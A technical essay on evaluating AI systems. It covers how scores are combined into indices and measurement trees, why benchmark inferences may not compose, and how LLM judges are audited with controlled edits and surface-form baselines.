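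In one case, an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. The raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the astonishment was "not explicitly stated". Another model turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of extensive experience as an educator, which the judge scored 5 and the raters 2.22. A judge of overclaiming must likewise decide whether to accept a statement in a summary that the study's data support but its text doesn't make. The specification's definition allows such statements, and an evaluator can test whether the judge does too by including some among the known-answer items.

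## Combining measurement functions into new ones

Summaries have to be complete and readable as well as faithful to the evidence, and a low overclaiming rate doesn't tell a buyer about either. An evaluator who measures each property separately has several measurement functions and may want to turn them into one:

M(a) = A(M₁(a), M₂(a), …)

The aggregation rule *A* previously combined verdicts on different cases. Here it combines scores for different properties.

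### Four operators

Suppose M₁ measures a summarizer's completeness and M₂ its faithfulness to the evidence, both from 0 to 1. System P scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for faithfulness. System Q scores 0.6 for both.

| Operator | Rule in this example | P | Q | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Half the weight on each score | 0.65 | 0.60 | P |
| Minimum | The lower of the two scores | 0.40 | 0.60 | Q |
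| Maximum | The higher of the two scores | 0.90 | 0.60 | P |
| Gate | The completeness score if faithfulness is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Q |

P's lead on the weighted mean also depends on the weights. If completeness gets less than 40% of the weight, Q is ahead.

The right operator depends on what the score is for. The minimum suits a product that is only as useful as its worst property, and the maximum suits a search for any sign of danger. A gate suits a requirement that nothing else can make up for, but it makes the score very sensitive to small differences near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a system with 0.49 for faithfulness gets 0, while one with 0.50 keeps its whole completeness score, even if the difference is noise.

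### Shared scales and acceptable trade-offs

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes two conditions for adding scores. Scores are commensurable if a difference of a given size means the same on each. They are compensable if, for the purpose at hand, a gain on one may offset a loss on another.

Putting completeness and faithfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable, because an extra 0.05 of completeness may be a much smaller improvement than an extra 0.05 of faithfulness. Even with equal weights, their mean ranks candidates almost entirely by faithfulness if the completeness scores all lie between 0.80 and 0.84 while the faithfulness scores run from 0.3 to 0.9.

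The operators differ in how comparable they require the scores to be. Suppose the faithfulness scores represent only an order, so that any strictly increasing function of them would serve equally well, and the evaluator takes their square roots. P now scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.63 for faithfulness, and Q scores 0.6 and 0.77. Q used to have the higher minimum, but now P does, by 0.63 to 0.60. The gate gives the same result as long as the evaluator also converts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71. A gate therefore needs no common scale. A minimum needs a scale on which completeness and faithfulness scores can be ranked against each other, and a mean also needs equal differences to have equal meaning.

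No amount of data can establish compensability, because it depends on what the user is willing to accept. In the case of legal research, Reynolds argues that a high score for quantitative work can't make up for a citation that leads nowhere. Even where trade-offs are acceptable, the weights express a preference over a certain range of scores. A buyer might give up a little faithfulness for a lot of completeness when both are near 0.9, and refuse the same exchange when faithfulness is at 0.4. (A later section covers indices whose weights come from fitting a model to a table of scores.)

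### Axioms that lead to the maximum

An evaluator can also state what the rule should do and work out which operators qualify. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) did this in *T-FIX* for a score of how closely a model's explanation matches expert reasoning. For sepsis prediction, one of their seven tasks, one criterion is that patients over 65 are at greater risk. A language model breaks an explanation into separate claims, removes those with no basis in the patient's data, and groups the rest by the criteria they relate to. It then labels each group's match to its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

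A claim can belong to several groups. A raised heart rate, for example, is strong evidence under one sepsis criterion and only loosely relevant to another. Havaldar and colleagues required the rule for combining a claim's scores to satisfy four axioms:

- A1: A claim with a complete match to any criterion scores 1.
- A2: Adding a match no higher than the claim's current score never lowers that score.
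- A3: A claim with only one match gets the score of that match.
- A4: No claim scores higher than its best match.

They prove that only the maximum satisfies all four. Take a claim with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. By A3, the 0.8 alone would give 0.8. By A2, adding 0.5 and then 0.2 can't lower the result, and by A4 the result can't exceed 0.8, so it is 0.8. A mean would give 0.5 and violate A2.

The proof relies on an unlisted assumption that the order of the scores doesn't matter. A rule that returns 1 if any score is 1, and otherwise returns whichever score comes first, satisfies all four axioms as written. Few evaluators would want that rule, and adding the assumption about order excludes it. With that assumption, A2, A3 and A4 are enough to single out the maximum, so A1 is redundant.

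The axioms justify the maximum only for purposes where strong evidence should make up for weak evidence, because A2 assumes that it does. The overclaiming specification requires the opposite, since one unsupported statement is enough for a summary to overclaim. If each statement were scored by how well the evidence supports it, reversing the axioms would single out the minimum. The reversed axioms are that adding a well-supported statement never raises a summary's score, and that no summary scores below its worst statement.

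The axioms also cover only one step of the T-FIX score. The final score is the mean over all the claims in an explanation, so an explanation with nine complete matches and one claim that contradicts the experts' criteria scores 0.9. The maximum depends only on the order of the three labels, whereas the mean also depends on a partial match being worth exactly half of a complete one.

### Measurement trees

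T-FIX nests one operator inside another, and larger evaluations can have many such levels. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) propose recording the whole structure as a measurement tree. They work at or with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A measurement tree has three ingredients:

1. Nested groups of data points. Any two groups either have no points in common or one lies inside the other.
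2. An observed value for each single data point, which is a leaf of the tree.
3. A summary function for each larger group, which turns the summaries of the groups directly below it into one summary.

Each group above the leaves stands for a construct, and the root group stands for the overall property. An ordinary accuracy score is a two-level tree whose leaves are verdicts and whose root is their mean.

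The paper's small example has four leaves with values 1, 3, 2 and 2, grouped as {1, 3} and {2, 2}. If every node takes the mean, both groups and the root get 2. If every node takes the maximum, the groups get 3 and 2, and the root gets 3.

The grouping can also change the result. Greenberg and colleagues redraw the tree with the groups {1} and {3, 2, 2}. Taking means now gives 1 and 2.33, and the root falls to 1.67, although no observation has changed, because the single 1 has as much influence as the other three values together. Taking maximums still gives 3. Anyone who takes a mean of means therefore has to justify the groups, which the tree at least makes visible.

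If two trees have the same groups and functions, one ranks at or above the other when its value is at least as high at every node. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. For example, P and Q can't be ranked because P is higher on completeness and Q is higher on faithfulness, a conflict that a single overall score would not show.

NIST researchers used the trees in a pilot of the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. The pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers (people who used a system and then answered a questionnaire), and annotators labelled 196 sessions. People gave all the ratings, which the researchers converted to a risk score from 0 to 10. Each tree has branches for model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. The branches mostly use means to combine scores, though field testing also uses some medians, and the root takes the maximum.

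| System and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television summaries without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The tree for system C shows where its 6.30 comes from. Annotators gave it 9.00 for not operating as claimed in model testing, but the figure was 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the system may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the scripts may not resemble real use.

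They also note that the high scores in model testing come from small samples. Taking the maximum makes such a score the root score, whereas averaging the three branches would have given 4.16. They don't rank the three systems, because the tasks differ and the pilot has no uncertainty estimates.

### An order at each node is not enough

Greenberg and colleagues say that a function "induces an ordering" if its outputs can be put in order. One of their lemmas states that a chain of functions induces an ordering if every function in it does. This is true, but the proof only shows that the final outputs can be put in order, not that a system with a higher score at a lower node also has a higher score at the root.

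Composing two measurement functions can reverse the order of the original scores, even if each function's outputs are ordered. For example, let f₁(x) = x and f₂(y) = −y. Both functions and their composition, f₂(f₁(x)) = −x, output ordinary numbers, so all three induce an ordering. But the composition maps 3 to −3 and 2 to −2, so the higher score becomes the lower one.

The missing condition is monotonicity, which means that raising any input to a node, with the others fixed, never lowers its output. If every node is monotonic, a system that scores at least as high as another on every leaf also scores at least as high at the root. Minimums, maximums, medians and means with non-negative weights all qualify. A node that measures how much annotators disagree does not qualify, because raising the lowest rating can reduce the disagreement.

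Mistakes about direction are easy to make. A questionnaire may have one item on how helpful a system was and another on how inaccurate it was, and averaging the raw answers would reward inaccuracy. CoRIx avoids this by making higher numbers mean higher risk throughout, though Greenberg and colleagues plan to handle direction more consistently. An evaluator should check every node, since one reversed input can be hard to notice in the final score.

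### When a node is a language model

Greenberg and colleagues include language models among the possible summary functions, although the CoRIx pilot used none. When a node takes a mean, a reader who has its inputs can recompute the output and see that the function is monotone. When a node uses a language model, the reader can still see the inputs and output, but the rule connecting them is in the model's weights. The tree then shows which evidence went into each node, but not how much each piece counted.

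Testing can recover some of what inspection no longer provides. If the model receives only three ratings from 1 to 5, it has 125 possible inputs. An evaluator can run them all, repeat the runs to allow for randomness, and check whether any of the 300 one-step increases in a rating lowers the output. The results would hold only for that version of the model and that prompt. If the model receives written comments instead, the evaluator can't test every input and has to rely on a sample.

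A node that returns text is another problem, because text has no natural order. The partial order between trees exists only if the outputs of every summary function are also partially ordered. A written summary at the root may be useful to a reader, but it can't be used for ranking until somebody adds a rule for comparing summaries.

### Rubrics as graphs

It is safer to let language models judge the individual criteria and have ordinary code combine the results. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. If a rubric says in prose that an unsafe answer can score no more than 2, a judge that reads the whole rubric may fail to apply the limit or apply it too early. The paper's software turns such rules into a graph before it processes any responses.

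The graph has criterion nodes, where a language model judges one criterion without seeing its judgements on the others, and three kinds of operator:

- TRANSFORM changes a judgement from one form to another, for instance from a label to a number.
- REDUCE combines several judgements into one, for instance with a mean or a minimum.
- GATE applies a cap, mask or veto to a score when a condition holds.

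For example, REDUCE could combine factuality and completeness, and GATE could then cap the result if the answer is unsafe. A last rule, Readout, converts the final number to the task's scale. The software saves every input and output, so anyone can replay the calculation from the recorded judgements.

Chen and colleagues compared the graph with a flat weighted rule, applying both to the same criterion judgements from the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The reference scores run from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each rule matched the reference score exactly, how often it came within one point, and how strongly its scores correlated with the reference scores.

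| Dataset | Exact, flat (%) | Exact, graph (%) | Within one point, flat (%) | Within one point, graph (%) | Correlation, flat | Correlation, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.26 | 50.05 | 77.03 | 78.75 | 0.664 | 0.678 |
| HelpSteer2 | 40.49 | 43.75 | 82.43 | 80.81 | 0.521 | 0.514 |
| BiGGen | 41.91 | 44.51 | 80.93 | 80.49 | 0.615 | 0.618 |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.96 | 33.32 | 85.74 | 86.75 | 0.401 | 0.392 |

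Exact agreement rose on all four datasets, but the gain on SummEval is smaller than the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the graph also raised the share of scores off by at least two points from 17.6% to 19.2%, so an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid large errors would prefer the flat rule there.

The comparison is good evidence that the combining rule matters even when the judgements stay the same, but it doesn't show which operator helped. The graph version also includes the Readout step, so some of the gain in exact agreement may come from how that step rounds scores to whole points.

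A graph also cannot correct bad judgements. With GLM-4.7 as the judge on HelpSteer2, the graph gave the exact score 36.1% of the time, while a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one score did so 37.1% of the time. The same model judges every criterion, so combining its judgements may not remove the errors they share.

A language model writes a new graph for each item. A validator checks that the graph has no loops and that its connections fit together, but it doesn't check whether the graph captures what the rubric means. Two items may therefore have different aggregation rules, and Chen and colleagues treat scores as comparable only within the same graph. Anyone who averages scores over a whole benchmark needs a separate reason to think that a 4 means the same thing on each item.

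### Chains of inferences

All of these operators combine scores from one evaluation. People also combine the conclusions of separate studies, and Reynolds argues that this can fail even when every study is sound. The non-composition principle is

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr(C) means that the evidence is strong enough to support inference C for its intended use. Evidence for C₁ and evidence for C₂ don't automatically add up to evidence for the chain that makes both inferences in turn.

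Reynolds's main example is a law firm in Ontario that wants to use a research assistant built on a language model. The model has a high benchmark score for legal reasoning, and the firm's lawyers will review every memo. To see whether the benchmark result applies to the intended use, Reynolds writes one record for the result and one for the use, both with the same five fields.

| Field | Benchmark | Intended use |
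|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of the model | The model with its legal database, prompts and lawyers' review |
| Population | New questions written to fixed templates | Two kinds of request from the firm's own files |
| Conditions | Fixed prompt, with the legal texts supplied | Live search of the firm's database, with written review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
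| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The two columns differ in every field, even though people might describe both as "legal tasks". A procedure that Reynolds calls a projectibility audit compares such records for each link in an argument. (An inference is projectible if the evidence justifies extending it from observed cases to a stated set of new ones.) The audit first checks alignment, which requires that the end of one link match the start of the next in all five fields or that separate evidence cover the difference. It then checks transmission, which requires that the two links have compatible assumptions and that the uncertainty carry over from one to the other.

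Alignment can fail even when the individual measurements are correct. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Suppose the application also overlooks a controlling case in 20% of its searches, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. A fifth of the final memos then have a serious defect that neither figure reflects, because neither study measured omissions.

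Reynolds also gives a commercial example. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools search trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Multiplying the two percentages in the constructed case would not help, because the omissions appear in neither. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) multiplies validity figures for three stages of evaluating AI agents: writing the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. If the stages retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic that assumes the failures are independent.

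The product is useful for showing that faults at several stages can add up to a large one, but it is hard to interpret as a quantity. Its three factors are one minus a distance between task distributions, a correlation between simulated and real outcomes, and a coefficient of agreement between raters. These measure different things, even though they share a range. Caban also couldn't obtain the rater agreement coefficient for any of the benchmarks examined.

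### When the links meet and the chain still fails

Transmission can fail even if all five fields match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the text after review. The probability of a final outcome for systems with a given score is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states *d* of the draft. A study of reviewers usually estimates P(Z | D), which leaves out B. The two are interchangeable only if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score reveals nothing more about how well the review will work.

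Suppose a strong AI system and a weak one each summarize 100 studies. The strong system overclaims in 10 summaries and the weak one in 30. Editors catch 36 of the 40 overclaims, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that 1% of the strong system's summaries and 3% of the weak system's will overclaim after editing. But suppose the weak system's errors are crude and the editors catch all 30, while the strong system's are fluent and the editors catch only 6 of 10. The actual rates are then 4% for the strong system and 0% for the weak one, so the weak system produces the better final text.

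One could object that this is another failure of alignment, because "overclaim" was too broad a category. Reynolds accepts that separate records for crude and fluent errors would have exposed the mismatch, and recommends them as a repair. But someone still has to know enough about editing to suspect that the kind of error matters, and comparing the original records would not have given them a reason to suspect it.

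### What the law firm can conclude

The firm can avoid much of this by studying its own work. Reynolds describes a test that uses 200 later files for each of two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. Two lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request before seeing any output. For a second set of drafts, the researchers insert similar but irrelevant cases into the search results.

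The firm sets its rule in advance. The evidence supports a use if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. The evidence defeats a use if the lower bound is above 3% or if such a citation remains. Otherwise, the use is unresolved. Reynolds made up the results to illustrate the method.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Bound on final rate | Memos' dead citations | Status |
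|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The citation rule is a gate, and keeping the rows separate prevents a low defect rate in one use from offsetting a high rate in another. If 90% of the firm's requests concerned termination clauses, an average weighted by that share would give a defect rate of 1.35% under ordinary conditions. The firm might then approve both uses, even though 9% of its memos on reasonable notice would be defective.

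These results don't depend on the benchmark score. The test covers one application, so the application's benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests and can't predict which will go wrong. Reynolds calls this replacement, meaning that direct evidence about the intended use makes the benchmark unnecessary for this decision but doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts anything. Replacement differs from composition, in which one study supplies a premise for the next, and from convergence, in which separate studies support the same claim. To test whether benchmark scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests.

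### What an average leaves out

A later study can use an earlier result only if the report kept the details it needs. Reynolds illustrates the problem with 100 items, each scored from 0 to 1 before and after a change in conditions. If δᵢ is the change on item *i*, the usual summary is the mean change, L = (1/N) Σ δᵢ. It is zero in all three of these states:

- State A: No item changes.
- State B: Fifty items improve by 0.20 and fifty get worse by 0.20.
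- State C: No item changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after.

The mean size of the changes, (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|, is 0.20 in B and zero in A and C, so it separates B from the others. No measure of change can separate A from C, because nothing changes in either. A firm that wants to know how often serious errors reach its clients needs the losses themselves, which it can't recover from a report that the average was stable.

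State B resembles real data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In their results for 32 pairs of models and benchmarks, the median net change was 0.0068, while the median size of the change on individual items was 0.0678, about ten times as large. Many of the pairs share models or questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 separate experiments.

Reynolds also simulated a system that always did badly on the same items, to check that estimates from limited data can tell the two kinds of problem apart. The estimated deterioration among the tenth of items with the worst changes was 0.0013 (true value 0), and the estimated loss among the riskiest tenth was 0.79 (true value 0.80). The simulation confirms that an almost perfectly stable system can still fail badly on some items, but it doesn't show how common such systems are.

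Keeping the results for each item fixes this. For the overclaiming evaluation, that means recording which summaries overclaimed and how, since a hospital can't tell from an overall rate of 10% whether the errors concern drug doses or the patients' age range. Developers who can't publish these results could give auditors access to them or release less sensitive data in enough detail.

### Whether validity theory already covers this

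The educational measurement scholar Michael Kane describes validation as setting out every inference between a score and its use, then checking that the whole argument is coherent, complete and plausible. A complete argument would include the assumptions that connect one study to the next. One could therefore reasonably object that the non-composition principle adds nothing to Kane's theory.

Reynolds concedes that the theory has room for these assumptions, but the reply is about how arguments are assembled in practice. Kane, following earlier researchers, wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the links connect. With AI, a developer may run the benchmark, another company may build the application and the customer may study the review process, so nobody plans the whole argument. Whoever assembles it can find the gaps by comparing the records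 field by field.

After this concession, the remaining dispute is whether the audit helps people find gaps they would otherwise miss. The law firm's results are invented, so they can't settle this. A direct test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same real arguments, with one group using the five fields and the other using Kane's general instructions, and compare the unsupported links each group finds.

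## Auditing an evaluation with controlled edits

An evaluator who has kept the result for each item can change one thing about an item and run the scorer again. Suppose a summary correctly reports the trial of aspirin and enoxaparin from the first section, including the 90-day window and the type of patient. Moving "within 90 days" to the start of the sentence doesn't change the claim, so a judge of overclaiming should return the same verdict. Replacing the description of the patients with "surgical patients" makes the claim broader than the trial supports, so the verdict should change. An auditor makes many edits of both kinds and counts how often the judge responds correctly.

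### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define the two counts formally. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who turned rubrics into graphs.) Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on an item x, and let T be an edit that turns x into Tx. An edit is harmless if the correct verdict on Tx is the same as on x, and meaningful if the correct verdict is different. Then

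S = Pr[ J(x) = J(Tx) ] over harmless edits

R = Pr[ J(x) ≠ J(Tx) ] over meaningful edits

Suppose an auditor makes 200 harmless edits and the verdict stays the same after 189 of them. The judge's invariance, S, is then 189/200, or 0.945. If the auditor also makes 200 meaningful edits and the verdict changes after 64 of them, the judge's sensitivity, R, is 64/200, or 0.32. The judge's verdicts are very stable under harmless edits, but they didn't change after 136 of the 200 edits that should have changed them.

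If each edit changes a different summary, chance could move S by about three points either way and R by about six. Edits of the same summary are not independent because they share its content. Chen and colleagues therefore give every original sentence equal weight and treat all its edits as one unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion. Rewriting a summary in a more formal style is harmless when the judge assesses overclaiming but meaningful when it assesses tone.

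### Why one number hides the fault

A scorer that labels every summary as sound never changes its verdict, so it has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. A scorer that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both scorers are useless, and the average of S and R is 0.5 for each.

The minimum of S and R is 0 for both of these scorers, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. But the minimum is 0.32 both for the judge in the example and for a judge with an S of 0.32 and an R of 0.945. The first judge misses most exaggerations, while the second changes its judgment when someone reformats a paragraph, so an evaluator would need to repair them differently. Chen and colleagues' rule is never to report R without S, and to treat R as uninterpretable if S falls below a floor set in advance.

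The judge in the example changed its verdict after 32% of meaningful edits and 5.5% of harmless ones. If the rates had been equal, the judge would have been reacting to the presence of an edit, regardless of its effect on the claim.

### Changes in the wrong direction

The idea comes from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to language models with a method called CheckList, and tested commercial systems that rate the sentiment of a text. In an invariance test, they replaced place names in tweets to airlines, which shouldn't affect the sentiment. Google's system changed its answer in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test, they added a phrase such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, which shouldn't make the sentiment more positive. Google's system rated the longer tweet more positive in 34.6% of cases. Nobody had to label the tweets,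 because each test compares two outputs of the same system.

A system that never changes its output would pass that directional test, since its rating never rises. R has the opposite weakness. It requires the verdict to change, but both its definition and the formula for estimating it count any change, even one in the wrong direction. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people decided which edits made a claim stronger, but those decisions determined only which edits entered the test.

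Suppose a judge calls every sound summary overclaiming and every overclaiming summary sound. Its verdict stays the same after every harmless edit and changes after every meaningful one, so it has an S of 1 and an R of 1 even though all its verdicts are wrong. High values of both are necessary but not sufficient for a valid judge.

A milder version of the problem is more likely in practice. Suppose all 200 meaningful edits exaggerated a sound summary, and 54 of the 64 changed verdicts went from "sound" to "overclaiming" while 10 went the other way. Counting only the correct changes lowers the sensitivity from 0.32 to 0.27. An auditor who already knows the direction of each edit can report this stricter figure without extra work.

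### Thresholds and the validity frontier

An evaluator can often trade S against R. If a judge grades how far a summary overclaims, the evaluator chooses the cut-off grade at which "sound" becomes "overclaiming". A cut-off that almost no summary reaches makes nearly every verdict "sound", which raises S and lowers R. Each cut-off gives an (S, R) pair, and Chen and colleagues call the set of these pairs the judge's validity frontier.

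Comparing judges at their default cut-offs can therefore mislead. Suppose one judge has an R of 0.9 and an S of 0.1, and another has an R of 0.2 and an S of 0.9. The first is more sensitive. But if the evaluator moves the second judge's cut-off until its R is also 0.9, and its S is then 0.2, the second judge is better at that level of sensitivity and may be better at every level.

To compare the judges on equal terms, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a grade, applied their own cut-offs to the grades, and used settings where S was at least 0.90. The judges were matched only approximately, with S ranging from 0.906 to 0.979, partly because some judges use so few grades that they allow few cut-offs.

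### Seven judges and two kinds of overclaiming

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice that a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They used two groups of meaningful edits. Scope edits widen the set of situations a claim covers, for instance by turning "some" into "all". Strength edits commit harder to a claim about the same situations, for instance by deleting "may". Each edit went through four steps:

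1. A language model writes the edit.
2. A model from a second family checks that the facts are the same and that only the intended kind of change took place.
3. Three people see both sentences and the evidence, without knowing which sentence is the edited one, and decide which of them, if either, claims more than the evidence supports.
4. Judges from other model families grade the sentences.

They had a good reason to have people decide the direction of each edit. In an earlier version, an edit was kept only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits, and each time its output acknowledged the change but treated it as unimportant. A test built this way would have contained only edits that a model could already recognize as widening the claim.

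The annotators labelled 478 edits, and pairs of annotators agreed on 85.2% of them on average. Removing the edits they rejected left 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones. The harmless edits changed the formatting, the level of formality or the order of clauses. Chen and colleagues had also planned to test padding and added explanations, but the annotators disagreed too often about whether these were harmless. The S values therefore don't cover the effect of length, one of the best-known influences on judges.

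| Judge | S | R | R for scope edits | R for strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
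| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

The figures in the worked example come from the means. Even the most sensitive judge missed 44% of the meaningful edits. When it graded a sentence twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Such noise can raise R by accident, but it would also lower S, and this judge's S was still 0.917.

There is strong evidence that these seven judges are much steadier than they are sensitive, but it is less clear how far this finding generalizes. Most of the seven are their makers' smaller models, so a larger judge might do better. Chen and colleagues say their results cover four domains but don't name the domains or report results for each, so readers can't check whether the pattern holds in all of them.

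### Scope and strength

All seven judges noticed scope edits more often than strength edits, with a mean gap of 0.121. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33 and said in advance that anything below 0.10 would refute them. The observed gap is above that threshold, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.052 to 0.189, so the true gap could be below 0.10.

The size of the edits doesn't explain the gap, since scope edits changed a sentence's length by a median of 5.0% and strength edits by 5.3%. Scope edits usually made sentences longer, and the judges graded longer sentences as slightly more careful, which should have made scope edits harder to catch.

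The division into two groups is less well supported than the gap. This table shows the judges' average sensitivity to each type of edit.

| Edit | Group | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 0.445 |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Strength | 0.379 |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Scope | 0.358 |
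| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 0.210 |

Dropping a condition counts as a strength edit, yet the judges noticed it more often than two of the scope edits. Deleting "within 90 days" arguably widens a claim's scope. Chen and colleagues report that a different grouping, which they devised after seeing the data, explains the differences between edit types slightly better than their original one.

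The individual rows are more useful to an evaluator than the groups. The judges did worst on removed hedges, missing 79% of them, and a word list is designed to find these changes. A list won't recognize every hedge, but running one alongside the judge would catch some of the removals the judge misses and take almost no extra compute.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies makes them generalize more. Chen and colleagues suggest this happens because the instruction makes models narrow the scope of their claims while stating them more strongly. Their abstract presents this explanation as a result, but the body of the paper lists both effects as not measured, so it remains a hypothesis.

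### Judges that react to too much

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had already tested judges for both invariance and sensitivity, although Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier research had tested only invariance. The 2024 study used 2,400 edited answers, of which 516 had harmless edits and the rest had errors that should have lowered the score. Chen and colleagues add the comparison at a matched level of S and the blind decisions about direction.

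The earlier results show that testing only harmful edits or only harmless ones can mislead. When Doddapaneni and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for an explanation and a score, it changed its score for 46% of the answers with factual errors and kept it for 71% of the harmless edits. With a grading rubric in the prompt, it changed its score for 27% of the answers with errors and kept it for 96% of the harmless edits. Someone who measured only invariance to harmless edits would have concluded that the rubric was a clear improvement. The rubric's three-point scale may explain part of the effect, since it left little room for scores to change. Widening it to five points helped slightly.

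Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found the opposite fault in judges that assess images and texts about images. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro original and edited versions of picture descriptions and answers about pictures. When it scored one version at a time, its score changed after 67.7% of the harmful edits and 56.6% of the harmless ones. When it compared the two versions, it preferred the original for 86.9% of the harmful edits, but 85.4% of the harmless edits also affected its verdict.

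Khan and colleagues recommend direct comparison as the most reliable method because it catches the most errors. On these figures, however, the judge hardly distinguished harmful edits from harmless ones. Direct comparison is still reasonable for identifying the better output when one is certainly better, but it is a poor choice when the two may be equally good. The harmless edits in this study were also harder to judge than formatting changes, because some began as attempted errors that the annotators decided not to penalize.

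Both studies checked whether the judges' written explanations mentioned errors that did not lower the scores. Some explanations did, which means a judge can notice a change and consider it too small to matter. But the explanations mentioned only a small share of these errors.

### Labels that form alone can predict

Evaluators usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a set of existing labels. That agreement is weak evidence that the judge measures the construct if someone could guess the labels without considering the construct. A surface baseline tests for this by using a simple predictor to guess the labels from the form of the text alone. Chen and colleagues used three such baselines, none of which was given the question or the evidence. One uses only length, another uses ten simple measures such as the amount of punctuation and the rate of hedging words, and the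 third uses short sequences of characters.

They trained the predictors on part of each label set and tested them on the rest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on sets that record which of two responses is better.

| Label set | Source of the labels | Predicted from form alone |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Which response the designers built as the better one | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | The same | 62.4% |
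| RewardBench 2 | The same | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | People's votes | 67.4% |

Chen and colleagues report that form alone predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, but that range covers only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses instead of pairs, and form predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance. In another set, where the labels followed directly from how the texts were generated, form alone predicted 99.6% of the labels.

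RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, limited the length of the better response in each pair to keep models from scoring well just by favouring long responses. This introduced the opposite bias. In the released set, the better response is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time, and a reward model that favours short responses gets an inflated score. Choosing by length came closest to chance on RM-Bench, which wrote every response in three styles and compared them in all combinations.

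These baselines change what an agreement score means. The documentation for MT-Bench gives GPT-4's agreement with human preferences as 80%, which is 30 points better than guessing but only about 13 points better than a predictor that uses only form. The 80% and the predictor's accuracy come from separate calculations, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why an evaluator should report the surface baseline next to the judge's agreement. Chen and colleagues propose reporting "validation power", the difference between human agreement with the labels and the surface baseline. When validation power is near zero, no level of agreement can show that a judge measures the construct.

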